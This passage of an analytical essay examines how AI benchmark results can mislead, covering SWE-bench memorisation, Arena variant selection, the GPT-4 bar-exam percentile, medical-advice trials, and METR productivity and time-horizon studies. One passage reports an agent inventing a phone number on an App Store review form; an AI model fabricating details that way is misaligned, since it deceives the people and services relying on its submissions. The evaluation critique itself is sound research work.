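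Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the task didn't state and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Memorization and flawed tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as scores rose in the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

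OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of the original repairs, sometimes word for word. This shows that all three had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This is plausible for the last few points, where so many of the remaining tasks are faulty, but less convincing for the earlier gains.

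OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. Scores on it were much lower at first. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, an anonymous commentary, gives Claude Opus 4.5 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, and concludes that "half the apparent skill was leakage". That doesn't follow, because Pro is meant to be harder. A model with no memory of either benchmark would also do worse on Pro, and nobody can say how much worse without a control.

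Later scores suggest that difficulty accounted for much of the gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memorization could have contributed, since those tasks are public too. But OpenAI had looked for leaks in February and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

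The same audit also found faults in Pro. An automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%, so OpenAI stopped recommending it. Some broken tasks could raise scores, because their tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The automated review put these at about 4% of the benchmark. If the other broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 77%. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or remembering them.

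A cleaner retest would use new problem reports from the same 12 projects, all dated after every model in the comparison was trained. It would include an older model as a control and run every model with the same harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", mentions a major upgrade to its own harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date could come from the harness. This retest still wouldn't show whether the projects' maintainers would accept the fixes.

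### Tuning an agent on twelve tasks

A harness can overfit, just as a model can. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared three programs that automatically improve an agent's prompts or software while its model, here GPT-5.5, stays the same. Each program tuned the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, with two attempts at each. They report combined results for all 22 tasks, and subtracting the results on the original 12 gives the results on the new ones.

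| Agent | Successes on the 12 original tasks (24 attempts) | Successes on the 10 new tasks (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 10 |
| Tuned by GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Tuned by Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| Tuned by RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

The untuned agent, which is the control, succeeded in 62.5% of attempts on the original tasks and 50% on the new ones, so the new tasks were probably harder. Only GEPA's agent did worse than the untuned one on the new tasks, and a difference of three attempts in 20 could easily be chance. The prompt GEPA wrote is better evidence of overfitting. It had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks among the original 12.

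Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, emphasise that it came first across all 22 tasks, with 72.7%. That total includes the 12 tasks it had tuned on. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL, although it had gained the least on the original 12.

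## Headline results that failed in another setting

Testing models on new questions can expose memorised answers, but it would not have revealed the problem in three of the best-known disputes over AI results. Meta announced a rating for a model it didn't release. OpenAI appears to have compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of exam-takers. Models that did well on written medical cases were little help to members of the public.

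### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena turns people's votes between two unnamed models into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, a post by Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, reported this ranking and then had to correct it. Willison had missed that Meta's announcement credited the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

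LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then tested the released version with the same kind of vote. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). The thirty-place drop may exaggerate the difference, because the gaps between neighbouring models are often marginal. The Decoder also notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a low rank on this leaderboard doesn't prove that a model is weak. But the released version also ranks well below second place on a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it 132 on the ECI, only four points above a Meta model from July 2024, and ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release.

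In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes a Meta spokesperson calling it "a chat optimized version we experimented with". The votes were sound evidence that people preferred this version's answers, but poor evidence about the version Meta released.

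LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and promised to tighten its policies. Readers could have caught the problem on the first day by checking the tested model's name, which ended in "Experimental". They could also have run the released version, because Meta had published its weights.

### Picking the best of many variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They argue that releasing only the highest-rated variant inflates the published rating, even if every variant is equally good.

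The paper's own experiment allows a rough estimate of the inflation. The researchers entered one model twice under different names, and the two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of 21/1.96, or 10.7 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, then for *N* equally good variants:

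expected inflation = *c*ₙ × standard error

Here *c*ₙ is the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Variants tested | *c*ₙ | Expected inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 |

A model with a 21-point lead wins only 53% of contests, but a lead that small can still affect its ranking. The two identical copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them. Chance differences of this size could move a model several places, though probably not thirty.

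Variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. If the variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, the highest-rated of 27 would lead the average variant by about 30 points, and half of that lead would be real. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

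The size of the effect is disputed. In the paper's summary, testing ten variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in its main text, testing twenty adds about 50. LMArena (now Arena) objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of ratings in the simulation arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, six times the standard error in the paper's own experiment. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If each variant received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error would be about 6 points and the formula above would give a gain of 14, so Arena's estimate is plausible.

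Arena also replied that the inflation shrinks as new votes arrive, because the luck that helped a variant win doesn't affect later votes. If a variant wins on 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, about a third of the inflation remains. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Fresh votes won't help if the chosen variant really is better at pleasing voters but no better at other work. Arena had earlier stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. Willison found that reply disappointing, because companies could still test dozens of models and release whichever did best. Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training material from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on similar questions,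 from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena answered that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of it is multiple choice and half is written. GPT-4 scored 298, and the most common pass mark is 270.

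OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4's bar exam score, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, identified unofficial charts based on the Illinois bar exam as the most likely source. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers, so the same score ranks lower against other groups.

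| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and infer its spread. For people who passed, the paper gives the 48th percentile in its abstract and the 45th in its results. A calculation from the assumed curve supports the lower figure. On that curve, GPT-4 beats about 62% of first-time takers, and about 30% of all first-time takers score below 270. Removing those 30% leaves GPT-4 ahead of 32 out of every 70 remaining takers, or 46%.

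The right row depends on the claim: the July figures suit a comparison with typical candidates, and the last row is closest to a comparison with lawyers. GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice part closely, with 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. The written score is less certain because the original graders had no official marking guide or special training, and they judged GPT-4's essays against sample answers whose own marks were unknown. If the true mark for the written work was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th on that part.

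The prompt also affected the score. Multiple-choice accuracy was 70.9% with a bare request to answer each question and 79.5% with a prompt that included worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. A reader therefore needs to know both the prompt and the comparison group to interpret a percentile.

GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 holds up much better than its headline percentile. Martínez puts the older model at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4 gained about 60 percentile points even by this stricter comparison. The claim that GPT-4 passed is also fairly safe, because the graders would have had to overrate its written work by more than 28 points to change the result. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. GPT-4 is now so far behind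 the best models that its exact percentile tells us little about what AI can do in law.

The July chart was available when OpenAI made its announcement, so asking who the test-takers were would have exposed the problem. OpenAI's results on other writing exams were also a good reason to check the marking of the bar essays. On two school English exams and the writing part of a graduate admissions test, GPT-4 ranked between the 8th and 54th percentiles and did no better than GPT-3.5. Those exams call for different kinds of writing, so these results don't show that the bar essays were overmarked.

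### Medical advice with a person in the conversation

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, which suggests they could help people decide whether to see a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

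Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
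| Chose the right response | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right response about as often as the people who used models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the three models suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average. About 26 points of the 60-point drop in the first row were therefore lost because the models did not suggest a relevant condition, and at least 34 more because participants left a suggested condition out of their answers.

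People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. People also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random. Part of the drop in score between the models' suggestions and participants' answers occurred simply because participants named fewer conditions, and one relevant condition was enough to score.

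The models usually named a relevant condition when they received the full scenario, so the trial is good evidence that their medical knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it, but poor evidence that they lacked that knowledge. Doctors learn to ask patients about symptoms they haven't mentioned, and a model that doesn't ask lacks a useful skill, so the failure wasn't necessarily the users' fault. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even without users, the models chose the right response only 56.3% of the time, so much of the error in the second row was their own.

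Two tests without human participants did little to predict how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to the results of people using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they tended to do well on different scenarios than people did. With only ten scenarios per model, either test could have missed a modest relationship.

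Still, the simulation would have been a useful warning. The models scored 34 points lower in it than they did alone, a little over half of the drop with real people. A small trial with real users and a control group would have been a better check, and developers could have run one before offering their models for this purpose.

The participants used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer ones would help people more. Much of the work from 2026 doesn't settle this, because it tests models without users. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions a doctor should consider before reaching it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test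 of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That study used written cases, so real conversations could go better or worse. A registered trial in China, listed by Veeva, addresses the question more directly because it randomly assigns people to use DeepSeek or a search engine. It also compares them with the model alone and with doctors.

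*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models, with beginners doing laboratory biology. Those with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. On a task that involved copying a chosen piece of DNA, they requested the correct materials about as often as beginners who had only the internet. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for this task. Poor results with users can therefore come from gaps in the model's knowledge as well as from failed communication, and researchers need to test the model alone to tell which.

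### Cases chosen because they failed

All three cases are well known because a headline result did not hold up, so they can't show how often headline results fail. Critics are also more likely to re-examine a claim that looks too good, and a re-analysis that confirms the original figure attracts less attention than one that contradicts it.

Studying only failed results can also make a check look more reliable than it is. Suppose a check flags 90% of artifacts but also 45% of real gains. A flag then only doubles the odds that a result is an artifact. A collection of failures can show how often the check flags artifacts, but not how often it flags real gains. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was a false alarm because the harness had held the score down. To learn how common false alarms are, researchers have to apply the same checks to gains that lasted.

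## Tests on real work

If a new model is more capable, people should be able to get more work done with it. Researchers check this in several ways, from office tasks graded by a specialist to real-world projects that an agent pursues for days. As a test gets closer to real work, it shares fewer causes of error with a benchmark. It also tends to cost more and produce fewer results, which makes it harder to tell models apart.

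### Job tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these tests to an ordinary benchmark. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. A model receives a request and some files, and has to produce work such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other people in the same occupation compare its version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

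A grader who works in the occupation being tested can penalise faults that no answer key lists. GDPval is otherwise still a benchmark, because the tasks are fixed, each request arrives complete, and a developer can train on similar requests. The grader may also not be a specialist. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. That is probably the version on the leaderboard Zhu used to predict GDPval from other benchmarks, so some of Zhu's success may reflect a shared grader.

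The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them, including product animations, building plans and small games. The projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. Agents received the original brief and files, and evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

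In the same autumn, AI looked nearly equal to professionals on one test and nearly useless on the other. Task length explains part of the difference, since the GDPval tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. If a longer project were a chain of seven-hour pieces, each with a 47.6% chance of being good enough, a 28-hour project would succeed about 5% of the time (0.476⁴). But half of the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the same calculation gives those a success rate of about 30% or better, so the overall rate should have been at least 15%.

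Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in video, audio and 3D design, where the agents of 2025 had trouble checking their own output. The scoring also matters, because a client may reject a whole project over one corrupt file, while a grader comparing two reports can still prefer the flawed one.

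Comparing a new model with its predecessor on each test is therefore a better way to tell whether it has improved than comparing scores between the tests. An acceptance rate near 2.5% can hardly show a gain, but Mazeika and colleagues also ranked the agents by comparing their results with one another. The newer agents generally ranked higher, even though clients would have rejected almost everything they made. Both tests are about a year old, and the best models have improved a great deal since those scores.

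### Would the people who need the work accept it?

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes go into its code. For a March note, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects which of the models' fixes they would accept. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

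Maintainers can be strict, and they disagree about style, so a low acceptance rate alone wouldn't mean much. As a control, METR gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of it came from reviewers who also turned down good human work. The 68% rate is based on 47 fixes, so it has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's intervals leave out. If the true rate were 61%, the model in the example would score 56% instead of 50%, which is too small a change to close the gap.

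METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a fix after comments, and better prompting might solve many of the style problems. But reading a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real problems" greatly overestimates what a model achieves when working alone.

The changes between models are more informative for judging gains. On the 95 problems from the three projects, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed the tests 51 times and Claude Opus 4 passed them 60 times, but METR found that maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Many of its extra passes were fixes that worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more problems than Opus 4, and its improvement was mostly in code quality. The benchmark score therefore rose more when maintainers saw little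 improvement, and it barely reflected the later gain in code quality, which they cared about. Differences of this size are rough with only 95 problems, but they show why it is useful to have both kinds of evidence.

Both measures rose over the whole period. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error of that difference is 5.5 points. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the study that did not set a benchmark record at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On this evidence, the gains on SWE-bench Verified carried over to work that maintainers would accept, though perhaps not fully.

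Maintainer review replaces the automatic grader but keeps the benchmark's tasks, which are old and public. A model that remembers the original repair might therefore pass both the tests and the review. An organisation can avoid this by testing models on its own unpublished work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from its staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. That is useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, but a single pass mark that every model misses can't show whether the newest models came closer to it.

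### Randomised trials with developers

All of these tests judge what a model produces. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that evaluators should instead compare what a person can do with the model to what that person could do before. They base this on 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to useful products. The most direct way to measure a model's effect on people's work is to randomly assign who uses it, or which tasks they use it on.

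Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

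This trial measured how long people took to finish work they had chosen themselves, so nobody could have trained a model for it and a lenient grader could not have affected the result. The slowdown surprised METR. The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The merge study makes the slowdown a little less surprising, since developers have to check and repair code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge. The trial also shows how badly people can judge their own speed, which weakens the evidence from surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them.

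The slowdown does not prove that the benchmark gains of 2024 and early 2025 were artifacts, because the trial compared working with AI to working without it. A newer model could have been much better than an older one and still have slowed these developers down. Measuring a gain would require running the same trial at two dates or with two models.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026.

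| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect, but the evidence for a change between the trials is stronger. If these are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter is a little over twice its standard error. Independence is doubtful because ten people took part in both trials. The six who didn't return may also have differed from those who did.

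METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

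For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, it saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. But if the developer withholds the two tasks with large savings from the trial, the trial can show a saving of at most four hours in 80, or 5%.

Other problems in the second trial make the size of the effect harder to estimate. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they could not easily report how long either had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had increased. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the mix of tasks and developers and estimated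 an overall speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large speedups. It can't account for people who never signed up.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore has good enough grounds to say that the new data suggest material acceleration, and also to call the method unreliable from now on. The selection problem gets worse as the tools get better. A real gain in the models would look to an ordinary reader like a disappointing result from an increasingly unusual group of volunteers.

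Studies can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by comparing people who use different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which everyone received the same task and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

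This design measures one model's advantage over another, which is what a launch announcement implies, and participants can't withhold their favourite tasks. Its weakness is that METR chose the task. A program's running time is easy to measure, and developers can readily train models on work with such a clear score. A trial with several fixed tasks, including some that need an expert to judge the result, would better show how widely the newer model's advantage applies.

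### One long attempt in the outside world

Some of the most striking claims about AI rest on a single project. Kapoor and colleagues argue for treating such projects as a method, which they call open-world evaluation. An agent gets a long, messy task in a real setting, people may help when something irrelevant blocks it, and experts study the record of what it did instead of reducing it to a score. Not all of their examples have every one of these features. In one, a researcher at Anthropic used Claude agents in a closed environment to build a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, for about $20,000.

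They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. But an agent may fail a task it could do because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because the budget runs out. People can sort out such accidents by hand for one task, but not for hundreds.

In the researchers' own first test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Existing benchmarks cover writing the code, but the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The project cost about $1,000. Development cost $25, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The records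 also contained evidence that the agent had invented a phone number for the review form, which a grader who checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed.

A success like this is hard to explain as a benchmark artifact, because leaked questions or a lenient answer key wouldn't get an app through Apple's review. But it is weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only success rates below 5%. If the experimenters tried several times and wrote up the best attempt, the evidence is even weaker, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the records and every intervention and, where they can afford it, report success rates in relation to the money spent.

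Open-world evaluations also share some weaknesses with benchmarks. A generous budget and a helpful engineer can improve an agent's results, much as a generous harness can. The experimenters choose the task and often provide the only account of it, so they can report selectively as easily as a company can in a launch announcement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the method can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ by more than two agents do. For the same reason, a new model's success isn't evidence of a gain until somebody has given its predecessor the same task, budget and help. This comparison also gets harder with time, because a later agent may find an earlier one's solution online.

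### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR's time horizon is a benchmark measure, although people often read it as a statement about jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that models performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. By February 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less.

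*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) is METR's update on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

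These numbers depend on how long people take to do the tasks, and few people will spend a week on a task just to be timed. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

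The rate of growth is more reliable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole curve up or down without making it steeper. An error that grows with task length would change the rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, METR may have used faster workers for the harder tasks. Suppose the people who did a 40-hour task work twice as fast as those who did a one-hour task. Growth from one hour to 40 would look like 5.3 doublings, but it would be 6.3 for workers of constant speed, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be about three months.

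The tasks leave out some kinds of work, which creates a larger uncertainty. METR (2026) says that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people. The November update addresses a related omission by testing judgement. It may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, for example, so there is much less to train on than in coding or mathematics.

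METR used at least two tests of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and in another, they scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

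The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless METR rated quality and usefulness separately. If the ratings are right, judgement has improved too, from a lower starting point. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each design needs an expert's time, and a scale with a few verbal grades can't show whether performance is doubling or improving slowly.

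The pattern resembles the earlier example in which a model's scores rose on new programming questions and stayed flat on translation. The long tasks are new, so their results are evidence of a real gain in work that a computer can check. The weaker results on judgement are a reason not to assume the same gain in everything a researcher does.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models less successful on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time on real work at OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the real-work task length at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

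Those ratios are not very reliable, partly because Naam converts one index into another instead of using horizons that METR measured. Some real requests are also impossible to complete as written. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. METR similarly warns in its note on limitations that a few broken tasks in its own set would reduce every model's 99% horizon to zero.

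Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. Impossible requests explain this less well, because a constant share of them should shorten the horizon without slowing its growth much. But employees may have given the October models harder work of the same length, as people tend to do with an improving colleague. OpenAI could check by running the June models on the October requests.

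## What usage and economic data can show

When people give harder work to an improved model, their choice is evidence about its capability. They picked the work for their own reasons and face the consequences if the model gets it wrong, so leaked test questions and lenient answer keys can't explain their choice. Usage data record millions of these choices, and economic statistics record some of their effects, but many things besides capability influence both.

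### From a new model to national statistics

A better model will show up in national productivity data only if people use it, their work changes, their employers produce more with the same labour, and the extra output is large enough to detect.

| Step | What people measure | What else moves the number | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Users, traffic, subscriptions | Price, placement in popular products, regulation, fashion | Days to weeks, or up to a year for renewals |
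| Changed work | Length of delegated tasks, hiring, hours | Company policy, training, interest rates | Months to a year or more |
| Firm output | Output or sales per employee | Demand, prices, other investment | One to several years |
| National statistics | Output per hour | The business cycle, the mix of industries, revisions | Several years |

The gain also shrinks as it is averaged over more work done without the model. Suppose a new model raises output per hour by 20% on the tasks people use it for. If those tasks take up a quarter of its users' time, their total output rises by 5%. If half the workers in suitable occupations use the model, output in those occupations rises by 2.5%, and if those occupations make up a fifth of the economy, national output per hour rises by 0.5%.

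### What repeat customers reveal

Sign-ups mostly measure attention. A launch, a free trial or a button in popular office software can bring in many people who have never compared the model with another. Their behavior after trying it is more informative.

Suppose one model gains 100,000 users in its launch month and another gains 20,000. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second are still using their model three months later, the second model has more users, 12,000 to 10,000. Most people who left the first model presumably found it no better than what they had before. But people also stay out of habit, or because they have built software around a model, so high retention is weaker evidence of a capability gain when leaving is difficult.

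Switching between models at similar prices is informative because it rules out the most obvious other explanation, that customers wanted to save money. *The AI Colander*, by the investor Tunguz, compares GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored within a point of each other on an index of benchmark results in July 2026, though GPT 5.5 cost 28% less to run. A customer who moved to GPT 5.5 may only have wanted to save money. One who paid more to move to Opus 4.8 probably found it better at something the index doesn't measure.

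Customers also show how much they trust a model by how much work they give it at once. Someone who used to ask for a single function and now asks for a whole program has probably had good results. But people can overestimate a model, so this measure should count only work that the customer ends up using.

A renewal is stronger evidence that a model is useful than a first purchase, because the customer already knows how well it works and what it costs. Annual renewals come too late to judge a single model, since the supplier will probably have replaced it by then. Monthly renewals are better, although many subscriptions cover every model the company sells.

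Market share could also show whether customers value what a benchmark measures. Economists often study such choices with a logit model of demand, which for two AI models *i* and *j* gives:

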